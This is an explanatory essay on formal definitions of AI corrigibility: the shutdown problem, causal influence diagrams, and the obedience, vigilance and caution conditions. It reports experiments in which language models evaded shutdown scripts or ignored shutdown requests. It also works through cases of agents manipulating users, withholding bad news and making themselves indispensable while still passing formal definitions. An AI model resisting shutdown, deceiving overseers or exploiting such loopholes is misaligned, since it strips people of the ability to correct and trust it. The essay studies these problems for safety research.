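# Formal definitions of corrigibility: what they guarantee, assume and leave out

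## The shutdown problem and how causal influence diagrams model it

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does not manipulate them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and posed a small version of it, the shutdown problem, that researchers still work on. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button and has no reason to interfere with the button beforehand. The button is a simplification, and Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to attach a literal one to an advanced system. Shutdown is a crude form of correction that can be described in a few lines of mathematics, and it raises the difficulties of correction in a simpler form.

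Researchers have since proposed several exact definitions of corrigible behaviour and proved theorems about them. Such a definition has to specify who acts when, what each party knows at that moment, and what would have happened otherwise. Causal influence diagrams, which represent decision problems as graphs, are one way to specify all of this.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

The shutdown problem concerns an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value under a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. If such an agent expects 10 units if it keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, then leaving the off switch alone is worth 7 units. If disabling the switch loses 1 unit but guarantees that the agent keeps running, that option is worth 9, so the agent prefers it even though its utility function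 has no term for survival. The agent also has an incentive to stop its programmers from changing its goals, by deception if necessary. Even if they realise that they meant to install a different utility function, the change scores poorly under the current one. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs do not pose this problem. It arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its operators out of pressing the button, or building a second agent that has no button.

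Researchers call this an argument from instrumental convergence. Staying operational helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals may all come to protect their own operation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument needs more premises than its users supply. An agent may have several final goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying on may serve one goal while damaging the set as a whole. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify the goals and how the agent weighs them. They need even stronger premises to conclude that agents would resist shutdown when staying on leads to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also frustrate many goals. The objection is fair and limits what one may infer about AI systems in general, but the design problem remains, because a designer who is unsure which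 goals an agent has ended up with still needs it to stop when told.

In experiments, some language models have avoided being shut down, though telling them to comply reduced the behaviour. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

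*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much larger test, which inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks. It covered 63,000 trials across seven models, and each agent had a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. The agents failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of trials, depending on the set of tasks. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on one set. Some agents confirmed that the request came from their trusted operator and still did not stop, citing unfinished work. The theory predicts this reason, although a stated reason is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

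### Four demands and five desiderata

Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility informally through four demands. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts by its programmers to alter it or switch it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
4. keeps itself correctable as it changes and as it builds new systems, so that any subagent it creates (another system to which it delegates work) is corrigible too.

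The paper rejects a penalty for deception as a way to meet the second demand. An agent that gains from its programmers' false beliefs would still gain from finding a way to produce them that the penalty's definition of deception misses. A system that runs such a search is dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail. The paper therefore aims for an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers in the first place.

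The same paper states five formal desiderata for the narrower case of a utility function and a shutdown button. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* labels them S1 to S5. The utility function must favour shutting down once someone presses the button (S1). It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press (S2) or to cause it (S3). It must favour building subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands (S4). Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary task (S5).

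S3 is meant to rule out a case where an agent scores higher when off but cannot reach its own shutdown button. Such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its operators press the button. Thorstad leaves this condition out of his version of the problem because, he argues, an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should encourage people to shut it down.

The formal list is narrower than the informal one. It omits the repair of broken safety measures and the general ban on deception, but adds S5, which requires the agent to be useful. Without S5, an agent that does nothing at all could pass. S4 and S5 also conflict. An agent that won't use any resources to keep its subagents correctable fails S4, but one that will may waste resources repeatedly checking that its off switch works. "Shutdown" also needs a definition. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it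 let go of the heavy machinery at once, but if it has to dismantle the building first, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days.

### Structural causal influence models

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formulates the shutdown problem in causal terms. It uses a framework that Philip Dawid proposed in 2002 and that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed for studying AI systems.

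The model's graph is called a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are decisions, utilities and other variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides. Any other arrow means direct causal influence. The arrows never form a loop.

A diagram of this kind shows which variables depend on which, but leaves open how. A structural causal influence model fills that in. Carey and Everitt define it as a tuple M = ⟨V, E, C, F, P⟩, where

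- V is the set of variables, divided into decisions, utilities and the rest;
- E is a set of random inputs, one for each variable that is not a decision;
- C lists, for each decision, the variables that the agent can observe;
- F contains a structural function for each variable that is not a decision, which computes its value from other variables and its random input;
- P is a probability distribution over the random inputs, which are independent of one another.

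A decision variable has no function until the agent supplies one. A policy π gives each decision a function from what the agent observes to what it does. Every variable then has a function, so the random inputs are the only source of chance, and their values determine all the others. Averaging over the random inputs gives quantities such as E<sup>π</sup>[U], the expected utility under π.

### Setting a request from outside

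These models distinguish between seeing that a variable has some value and giving it that value. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates the difference with a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90 per cent of the time when it is on and 10 per cent when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 90 per cent, but someone who lays healthy turf should leave it at 50 per cent, because new turf has no effect on the sprinkler. Laying the turf is written as do(grass = healthy). In general, do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, so it can affect variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

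Let H be the human's request, with H = 0 for "shut down", and let S record the result, with S = 0 for an agent that is off. Suppose an agent flatters its user so well that the user never asks it to shut down. The probability that the user asks and the agent stays on, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0), is then 0 simply because the user never asks, so this doesn't show whether the agent would obey. Carey and Everitt instead define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. To check this condition, one sets the request to "shut down" from outside, leaving the agent and its flattery unchanged, and works out whether the agent stops.

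The trials by Biyani and colleagues come close to an experimental version of do(H = 0), because the experimenters insert the request whether or not the conversation would have led anyone to make it. The match is imperfect because the recording may come from a different agent, in which case the trial does not show what the agent under test would have done before the request arrived.

An intervention on S also defines U<sub>S=0</sub>, the utility that the human would have had if the agent had been off and everything before the shutdown had been the same. Computing it means keeping the policy and the draw of random inputs, replacing the function for S with the constant 0, and recalculating U. If U has a lower expectation than U<sub>S=0</sub> given what the human knows, then on that information letting the agent run is worse than shutting it down. U<sub>S=0</sub> need not be zero, the neutral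 level. Shutting down a system that runs an electricity network, for example, could leave people far below neutral.

Carey warns that some counterfactual quantities combine incompatible versions of the same event, so experiments cannot measure them without untestable assumptions. This is less of a problem for this comparison, because what the human knows when making the request comes before the shutdown, and setting S does not change it. In principle, one could estimate the expected value of U<sub>S=0</sub> by shutting agents down at random and recording how people fared.

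### The general shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any model with one agent and two decisions that contains the chain

D<sub>1</sub> ⇢ H ⇢ D<sub>2</sub> ⇢ S ⇢ U.

A dashed arrow stands for a path of causal influence or information, possibly through further variables. D<sub>1</sub> is what the agent does before the human decides whether to step in. H is the request, and D<sub>2</sub> is the agent's response to it. S indicates whether the agent and any subagents have shut down. U is how good the outcome is by the human's true values, which may differ from what the agent maximises. The model of Soares and colleagues had no such variable. Including U makes it possible to assess whether the human benefits, and Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ 0.

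The model separates the response D<sub>2</sub> from the shutdown S because the agent's decision may not determine whether it shuts down. An agent may try to stop and fail because it created subagents at D<sub>1</sub> that don't take orders. Or the human may unplug the agent, in which case H determines S whatever the agent decides. The human's behaviour is also a structural function, and it can be any function, so the model can represent a careless, deceived or irrational overseer.

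The set-up covers a single yes-or-no request. For an agent that runs over many steps, one can pose a separate problem at each step, where D<sub>2</sub> is the current decision and D<sub>1</sub> is all the earlier ones.

In the basic chain, H is by definition the human's own request, but a real agent receives a message and has to judge who sent it. Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without the checking tool, in which they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read as part of their task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in response to 26 of 32 such requests, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped in response to none. To represent this problem, the diagram would need a variable for the message, separate from H.

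### A chatbot that can manipulate its user

Carey and Everitt use a small example throughout, in which a highly capable future chatbot has been rewarded in training for the time people spend talking to it. Some people value the conversation and some do not. The bot can steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new chat window and continue.

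| Variable | Place in the chain | Meaning | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | background | 1 if the human values the conversation, 0 if not | a fair coin |
| m | D<sub>1</sub> | 1 if the bot manipulates the human | the bot chooses |
| h | H | the request; 0 asks for shutdown | h = m XOR l |
| o | D<sub>2</sub> | the bot's response to the request | the bot chooses |
| s | S | 1 if the bot keeps running, 0 if it is off | s = o |
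| u | U | the human's utility | u = s(2l − 1) |

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. Without manipulation (m = 0), the request therefore equals l, and the human asks for shutdown exactly when they do not value the conversation. With manipulation (m = 1), the request flips, so a person who would rather leave asks the bot to continue and one who enjoys the conversation asks it to stop. A running bot is worth +1 to someone who values the conversation and −1 to someone who does not. A bot that is off is worth 0 to both, so U<sub>S=0</sub> is always 0.

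The coin is the only source of chance, and the bot cannot observe it directly. A policy for this bot is a choice of m and a rule that maps h to o. The table omits conversation time, the quantity that training rewarded, because it isn't needed to work out what a policy does to the human.

### What it means to certify a behaviour

Under these definitions, certifying a behaviour means proving that it follows if the assumptions hold in the model. The line s = o in the table is one such assumption. A bot that had copied itself to another server would violate it, so a theorem that relied on that line would not apply to that bot. Carey acknowledges that most cutting-edge AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and that what an agent has learned about causes is often spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it. Many of the conditions also require probability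 one, which no finite number of trials can establish.

A theorem's guarantee also depends on the kind of property it concerns. Carey and Everitt define theirs by the agent's behaviour, meaning its policy and the consequences, so an auditor can test for it without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises anything. The result holds only for a particular human in a particular setting, and it does not show why the agent acts as it does.

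The five desiderata of Soares and colleagues concern incentives, and Everitt and colleagues formally define two kinds. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent can affect its own utility by influencing that variable. A designer would want a shutdown request to have a response incentive but not an instrumental control incentive. Both definitions concern optimal policies for a known objective, so they are less informative about a system that optimises poorly or whose objective nobody can state.

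A third type of definition restricts the agent's preferences between outcomes and derives its choices from those preferences. One example is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems on agents that prefer some outcomes with the button unpressed.

The chatbot might leave m at 0 only because it never learned how to flatter anyone. It would then not manipulate anyone even though its objective still rewarded manipulation, and an upgrade that taught it to flatter could lead it to start manipulating people without any change to the objective.

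## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call their behavioural version of corrigibility shutdown instructability. Roughly, a policy has this property if the agent stops when told to, the human tells it to stop whenever they should, and stopping does not leave people below the neutral level on average. They prove that every such policy is beneficial, meaning its expected utility for humans is at least zero.

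### The three conditions

Let k stand for what the human knows when making the request, or more exactly for the values of all the variables that feed directly into it. The human is vigilant if

E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k] ⟹ H = 0.

In words, if letting the agent carry on is worse in expectation than shutting it down, given what the human knows, then the human asks for shutdown. Let C be 0 when the human is vigilant and 1 when they are not. A policy π is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

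1. Obedience: P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
2. Ensured vigilance: P<sup>π</sup>(C = 0) = 1.
3. Caution: E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

Vigilance is defined using expectations under the agent's actual policy and the true probabilities, whatever the human believes. Someone who trusts a reassuring lie can therefore fail to be vigilant even if they act sensibly on their beliefs. Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown when necessary but also permits unnecessary requests, so a human who always requests shutdown is vigilant however little they know. Knowing more about what the agent will do lets a human stay vigilant with fewer requests.

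Each condition rules out a failure that the other two allow. An obedient agent does not ignore a shutdown request or create subagents that ignore it. But it could still talk the human out of making the request, so the definition also requires vigilance.

An agent might also leave the human with no good reason to request shutdown. Suppose an agent takes over a town's water supply and dismantles the old pumps. It runs the supply badly, which gives the town a utility of −5, but shutting it down would now give −10. A vigilant human therefore lets the agent run, and the town stays at −5. The agent is still obedient, because it would have stopped if asked. Carey and Everitt added caution to stop agents from making themselves indispensable in this way. The water agent fails this condition because the expected utility after shutdown is −10.

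They also define a weak version, which keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with P<sup>π</sup>(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. The agent then has to obey only the requests that actually occur. Suppose everyone who used the chatbot from the running example enjoyed talking to it, so nobody ever asked it to stop. Even if it were built to ignore such requests, it would be weakly shutdown instructable. It would fail the full definition, because it would keep running if an outside intervention set the request to "shut down".

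### Eight policies for the chatbot

In the chatbot example, half of users value the conversation, and manipulation flips the user's request. The bot can respond in four ways: always stay off, obey, do the opposite, or always stay on. Combining these with the choice of whether to manipulate gives eight policies. All eight are cautious, because a bot that is off is worth 0 to everyone.

| Manipulates? | Response to the request | Expected utility | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? | Shutdown instructable? |
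|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | always off | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| No | obey | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| No | invert | −1/2 | no | yes | no |
| No | always on | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Yes | always off | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes | obey | −1/2 | yes | no | no |
| Yes | invert | 1/2 | no | yes | no |
| Yes | always on | 0 | no | no | no |

Each utility is an average over the two equally likely kinds of user. A bot that obeys without manipulating runs for the user who values it (utility 1) and stops for the other (utility 0), so its average utility is 1/2.

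The bot that manipulates and obeys fails vigilance. A user who knows they dislike the conversation, and would be better off if the bot stopped, ends up asking it to continue. The bot obeys, which results in a loss of 1. An auditor who tested only for obedience would pass this bot, because it stops whenever someone inserts a shutdown request.

If the bot manipulates the user and then inverts the request, the two reversals cancel out. A user who dislikes the conversation asks the bot to continue, and it stops, while a user who enjoys it asks the bot to stop, and it continues. No user is left with a bot they would be better off without, so vigilance holds, and expected utility is as high as with the honest, obedient bot. The bot is not obedient, because it keeps running when asked to shut down. It does satisfy what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, which requires an agent to shut down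 when that is the better option, whether or not anyone asked.

The bot that stays on without manipulating also fails on obedience. Users who want to leave ask it to stop, so they are vigilant, but it ignores them. It loses 1 on each of these users and gains 1 on each of the others, for an average of 0. That makes it beneficial by Carey and Everitt's definition, so a policy can be beneficial without being shutdown instructable.

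Both bots that always stay off pass caution, including the one that manipulates people first. In this model, manipulation affects utility only through its effect on the request. If being manipulated lowered a user's utility by 0.2 regardless of what happened next, U<sub>S=0</sub> would be −0.2 for a manipulative bot, because shutting it down does not undo the manipulation. All four manipulative policies would then fail caution.

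### Why these policies are beneficial

Carey and Everitt prove the result by dividing the things the human might know into two sets, A and B. A contains every k that has positive probability and satisfies E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k], which means that running is worse than shutdown. B contains every other k that has positive probability.

1. Take any k in A. The human is vigilant with probability one, so given k they ask for shutdown with probability one.
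2. By obedience, the agent shuts down when someone sets H to 0 from outside. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so the agent also shuts down when the human makes the request unprompted. Given k, therefore, S = 0 with probability one.
3. For the same reason, setting S to 0 changes nothing here. U and U<sub>S=0</sub> are then equal, and E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] = E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k].
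4. Now take any k in B. By the definition of B, E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] ≥ E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k].
5. Average over every k, weighting each by its probability. What the human knows is settled before the agent responds, so setting S to 0 does not alter the weights. This gives

E<sup>π</sup>[U] = Σ<sub>k</sub> P<sup>π</sup>(k) E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] ≥ Σ<sub>k</sub> P<sup>π</sup>(k) E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k] = E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>].
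6. By caution, E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0, so E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ 0.

The equality in step 3 contradicts the definition of A, so A is empty. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance therefore never puts the human in a position where, given what they know, letting the agent run is worse than shutting it down. This is stronger than a claim about the average, and it doesn't depend on caution, which is needed only for the comparison with zero in step 6.

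Step 2 relies on obedience only to requests the human actually makes, so weakly shutdown-instructable policies are beneficial too. Full shutdown instructability matters when the human's values or behaviour might change, because they might then make requests they would not make now.

None of the three conditions can be dropped. In the table, the bot that inverts requests without manipulating is cautious and ensures vigilance, but its expected utility is −1/2. The bot that manipulates and obeys is cautious and obedient, but its expected utility is also −1/2. The water agent is obedient and ensures vigilance but is not cautious, and it leaves the town at −5.

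The argument also gives a bound on what small failures cost. Suppose that running is never worse than shutdown by more than K units. Within A, the human can then lose only when they fail to ask or when the agent fails to obey, so

E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] − K × (P<sup>π</sup>(C = 1) + P<sup>π</sup>(S ≠ 0, H = 0)).

For the bot that manipulates and obeys, K is 1 and the human lapses half the time, so the bound is −1/2, which equals the bot's score. If K is a million, one lapse in a thousand could mean an average loss of 1,000 units, so a low failure rate is reassuring only if the worst outcome is not too bad.

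### Comparison with the four demands

Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or shut it down. Obedience covers only shutdown, because the model has no variable for a change to the agent's objective.

Shutdown instructability partly covers the demand that an agent repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault. If the cable between a shutdown button and the agent breaks, and someone presses the button without effect, the agent counts as disobedient even though it never received the request. To satisfy the definition, it has to make sure that a request leads to shutdown, which may mean repairing the cable. This applies only to equipment that connects the request to the shutdown. An agent that lets an audit log fail can still satisfy the definition if the failure does not affect obedience, vigilance or caution.

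Carey and Everitt define S to be 0 only if the agent and any subagents have shut down, so the theorem covers subagents without a separate argument. But determining S is difficult, because somebody has to decide what counts as a subagent and find out whether it is off. For example, an agent might hire a contractor, or publish instructions that other AI systems follow. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that switching off a system may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work. They write that, ideally, a system that shuts down should cease to influence the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. Few agents could literally cease to influence the world, since anything an agent has built goes on having effects.

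Soares and colleagues also required any agent that the system creates to be corrigible itself. S is a weaker test of subagents, because it can still be 0 when a subagent deceives people but stops on command.

The ban on manipulation and deception is where the two accounts differ most.

### Manipulation that the definition permits

Carey and Everitt's main worry about manipulation is that a powerful agent might use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. They argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways. Caution helps rule out threats, because an agent that would do damage when switched off has a lower U<sub>S=0</sub>. The argument is weaker for deception and withheld information, because vigilance depends on what the human knows, which the agent can affect.

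For example, suppose that an agent draws up plans for a hospital. Nine plans in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth −5. The agent can tell which is which but sends the same reassuring report with all of them. Given that report, letting the agent continue is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, more than the 0 from shutting down, so a vigilant human need not ask it to stop. If the agent would stop when asked, it meets all three conditions. Honest reports would have let the human stop the bad plans, raising the average to 0.9. Withholding information or lying violates vigilance only if it leads the human to let the agent run when, on the evidence they have, shutting it down would be better on average.

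The example also shows that the definition permits rare large losses if frequent small gains outweigh them. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any aversion to risk, so if people dread the bad plan, its value of −5 should account for that. But this assumption doesn't change the fact that the agent knew the plan was bad and the hospital did not.

Carey and Everitt describe several kinds of manipulation that their definition allows. An agent may influence a person's mood, their preferences, or the instructions they give about anything other than shutdown. But it must also do enough good that leaving it on is better than shutting it down, since otherwise a vigilant human would ask it to stop. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 5 units of harm. The definition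 compares the total of 95 with what would happen if the agent were off, not with the 100 that people would have had if the same agent had cured cancer honestly. A more useful agent can therefore manipulate people more and still satisfy the definition.

Influence over preferences causes a further problem, because U depends on what people value. Suppose the chatbot's manipulation changes what users value, rather than flipping their request, so that everyone wants the conversation to continue and says so. An obedient bot then scores 1, twice as much as the honest bot. It passes all three conditions if U follows the new preferences. If U follows the old ones, the bot fails vigilance, because users who would originally have wanted to leave don't ask for shutdown when they should. The modeller has to choose which preferences U follows, and neither choice is right in every case. Carey points out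 in his thesis that people may discover new interests while using a recommender system, and that this may be desirable if the system has not manipulated them.

Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow an agent to manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as other good acts offset the harm. The agent could frighten an inattentive user with invented stories about rogue AI until they ask for shutdown at the slightest doubt. Thorstad's case for letting agents encourage shutdown before a catastrophe is a good reason to allow honest warnings, but a much weaker reason to allow invented stories. The conditions distinguish between the two only by how well off people end up.

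Finally, the definition allows an agent that is always shut down, provided it is cautious, because running is never worse than shutdown for an agent that never runs. Soares and colleagues included usefulness among their formal desiderata. Carey and Everitt leave it out of the definition and propose adding it in the design by having the agent maximise a task reward subject to the three conditions.

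### Shutdown can still be costly in some circumstances

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility", and Carey repeats this in his thesis. The formula is weaker because E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] is an average over everything that might happen, so an agent can count as cautious even if shutting it down would be disastrous in some circumstances.

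Suppose an agent runs an electricity network and removes the manual controls, which people need only during storms. On nine days in ten, people's utility is +2 if the agent is shut down, thanks to repairs it has made, and +3 if it keeps running. On the tenth day there is a storm, and the utilities are −10 and −8. The expected utility after shutdown is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the agent is cautious. During a storm, a vigilant human lets the agent run because −8 is better than −10. The agent can therefore satisfy the whole definition, with an expected utility of 1.9, even though it has made itself indispensable when people might most want an alternative.

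A stricter condition would be E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k] ≥ 0 for every k that can occur. Combined with obedience and vigilance, this would keep expected utility at or above zero whatever the human knew, not just on average. The network agent would fail this condition, and so would a surgical robot if stopping partway through an operation left the patient with an open wound, even if no better design was possible. Such a robot could pass only if "shutdown" included closing the wound or handing over to a surgeon.

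The result also depends on which level of utility the modeller sets as zero. Carey and Everitt treat zero as a neutral level and note that one can shift any utility function to make zero represent whatever level one requires. An agent sent into a disaster area may fail the caution condition simply because people there are far below neutral whether it is on or off. Setting zero at the level of utility they would have without the agent avoids this problem, but the modeller must then estimate that level.

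Nayebi adapts the three conditions to a different model and changes caution from a restriction on what the agent may do, as in Carey and Everitt's version, to an assumption about the setting. His average covers the state of the world when the game begins, so it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This makes sense in his one-round game, where the agent has no earlier move it could use to make itself indispensable. In a longer interaction, however, an agent could spend months making itself indispensable without violating the condition.

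### Why the property belongs to the agent and the human together

Whether a policy is shutdown instructable depends on how the human behaves. The chatbot that obeys without manipulating is shutdown instructable with the user in the example. If the user is careless and never asks it to stop, the same bot runs for everyone and fails vigilance. Its expected utility then falls from 1/2 to 0.

Nayebi gives a starker example, in which an agent always waits for approval and tells the truth. Letting it act is worth −2 and shutting it down is worth −1. The human approves everything, so the outcome is −2, even though the agent meets the formal desiderata of Soares and colleagues that apply to a single round. A vigilant human would have shut the agent down, but the outcome would still have been −1 because the example also violates caution. In Nayebi's opposite case, an agent disables its off switch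 and then does something worth a small positive amount. He concludes that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. Carey and Everitt's theorem connects the two by also requiring vigilance and caution.

Vigilance describes the human, but Carey and Everitt require the agent's policy to ensure it. An agent with an inattentive overseer can pass by giving clearer warnings, or by shutting itself down in the cases the overseer would miss. If it does neither and the overseer lapses, the policy fails. An auditor who approves an agent for one group of users therefore can't assume the result holds for another group, or for the same people when they are tired.

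The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about such interruptions, notes that people tend to defer to machines even when the machines are wrong, and that vigilance decays in people who monitor a process that rarely needs them to act. A safer agent needs fewer shutdown requests, so its overseer could be more likely to miss the few that are needed. The article adds that the focus on oversight shifts liability to front-line workers who don't control the system, whereas Carey and Everitt's definition counts a lapse as a failure of the agent's policy.

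They do not say how to build an agent that keeps its overseer vigilant. Carey writes in his thesis that a theory of this is still needed, particularly of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information the overseer needs.

### Leaving out intent and other instructions

Soares and colleagues said that an agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt's conditions depend on what happens rather than on what the agent attempts, so an agent that lies to avoid shutdown but convinces nobody may pass, although most people would want to know that it had tried. The conditions may also fail an agent for honestly passing on a false report, if the report causes a lapse in vigilance.

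Carey and Everitt expect that a direct definition of corrigibility would need a formal account of intent. In one such account, based on causal models, an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence is why its policy is optimal. But whether an agent meets this definition can depend on how an analyst draws the model. Carey shows this for a closely related idea, an agent's incentive to control a variable. The example is a system that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as one agent pursuing reward, it has an incentive to shape its future surroundings. If the analyst treats only the part that chooses the action as the agent, its effect on those surroundings is a side effect. The physical system and any harm it causes are the same in both models. A definition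 based on behaviour avoids this problem, but it ignores failed attempts that might succeed later.

The definition is also limited because it covers only one yes-or-no instruction, whether to shut down. Carey and Everitt defend this restriction by arguing that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off, so people who can reliably shut an agent down can then make whatever other changes they want. That is a strong argument when stopping the agent does little harm. It helps less when stopping the agent would do serious harm, or when people want it to abandon one task and continue with the rest. The model can't represent an instruction to abandon only one task, and an agent could satisfy the definition while ignoring every instruction except "shut down".

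A yes-or-no request also makes silence equivalent to approval. H is 1 both when the human has considered the agent's plan and agreed to it and when they have fallen asleep. Vigilance distinguishes these cases only when letting the agent run is worse than shutting it down.

Applying the definition separately at each step of a long interaction does not prevent a gradual loss of control. Suppose people slowly forget how to do the agent's work, so that shutting it down would leave them at +10 in the first month, +9 in the second, and so on. The agent is cautious through the eleventh month, when the value reaches 0, and first fails to be cautious in the twelfth, after people have lost most of their ability to manage without it.

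## Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Shutdown instructability relies on somebody watching the agent and telling it to stop whenever it should, which is impractical if the agent works overnight or on thousands of tasks at once. Carey and Everitt therefore also study shutdown alignment, the property of stopping when it should without waiting for an instruction. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment gives the same guarantee of non-negative expected utility, but it gives people less control if their values or behaviour change.

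### Stopping without being asked

As before, k stands for what the human knows when making the request. A policy π is shutdown aligned if, for every k that has positive probability,

E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k] ⟹ P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | k) = 1.

The condition requires the agent to shut down if, given what the human knows, running is worse in expectation than shutdown. The request H does not appear in the condition. An aligned agent may also shut down more often than it needs to.

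Shutdown alignment is equivalent to a simpler condition, that E<sup>π</sup>[U | k] ≥ E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | k] for every k that can occur. If an agent is off for a given k, the two expectations are equal, as in the proof for shutdown instructability, so running an aligned agent is never worse than shutting it down. Averaging over k and applying caution, as in the last two steps of that proof, then shows that every cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial.

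The simpler condition also implies that an aligned agent ensures vigilance automatically. Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown only when running is worse than shutting down. With an aligned agent it never is, so even a sleeping human counts as vigilant. If a cautious, aligned agent is not shutdown instructable, it must therefore be disobedient.

In the other direction, every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, because obedience and ensured vilgilance leave no k for which running is worse than shutdown. Shutdown alignment therefore permits some of the same deception. The agent that sends a hospital the same reassuring report whether the plan is good or bad is shutdown aligned, even though it knows which plans are bad, because the definition uses the hospital's information and not the agent's.

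### An aligned chatbot that disobeys

Four of the eight chatbot policies are shutdown aligned. Three of them are also shutdown instructable. The fourth manipulates the user and then inverts the request, which shows that shutdown alignment does not imply shutdown instructability. The bot cannot observe whether a user values the conversation, but because its manipulation flips the request, it can infer this by inverting the request and stop for the users who dislike the conversation. Carey and Everitt expect that a real aligned system would more typically infer people's preferences from earlier interactions or other data.

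Such a system has an advantage when users aren't paying attention. Suppose a bot can tell from past conversations which users dislike talking to it, and stops for exactly those users. If its users become careless and never ask it to stop, it still averages 1/2, while the honest, obedient bot drops to 0. The advantage lasts only as long as the bot correctly judges who dislikes talking to it.

### When an aligned agent has to obey

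Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it obeys the requests that actually occur, if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent does not always shut down.
2. Its decision D<sub>2</sub> settles whether it shuts down.
3. It stays uncertain about the human's values. If the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then as far as the agent can tell, shutdown may be the better option.
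4. It is cautious.

An aligned agent must obey a shutdown request mainly because it is uncertain whether the person would be better off if it stopped. If it ignored the request, it would risk running when stopping would be better for that person, and an aligned agent is not allowed to take that risk.

Even a tiny chance is enough, because alignment has to hold separately for each thing the human might know. Suppose 999 in 1,000 requests to shut down a bot are accidental taps by people who enjoy the conversation. Ignoring all requests would give an average utility of 0.998 per request, while obeying them would give 0. But the one person who meant to shut the bot down knows they dislike the conversation, so a bot that ignores them is not aligned. An agent that maximised average utility would ignore the requests, and the theorem does not apply to it.

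The condition is much more demanding in another respect, because it has to hold for every policy the agent might follow and for whatever it might observe. The bot that manipulates and inverts violates it, because when this bot receives a request to stop, it knows for certain that the user enjoys the conversation. More generally, an agent that learns enough about its users will eventually become certain about some of them, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect it to obey.

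The formula in the paper is stricter still. It compares running with shutdown under the agent's actual policy, and running an aligned policy is never worse than shutting down. An aligned agent can satisfy the formula only trivially, when the human never asks for shutdown. Even the honest, obedient chatbot fails, because half its users ask it to stop.

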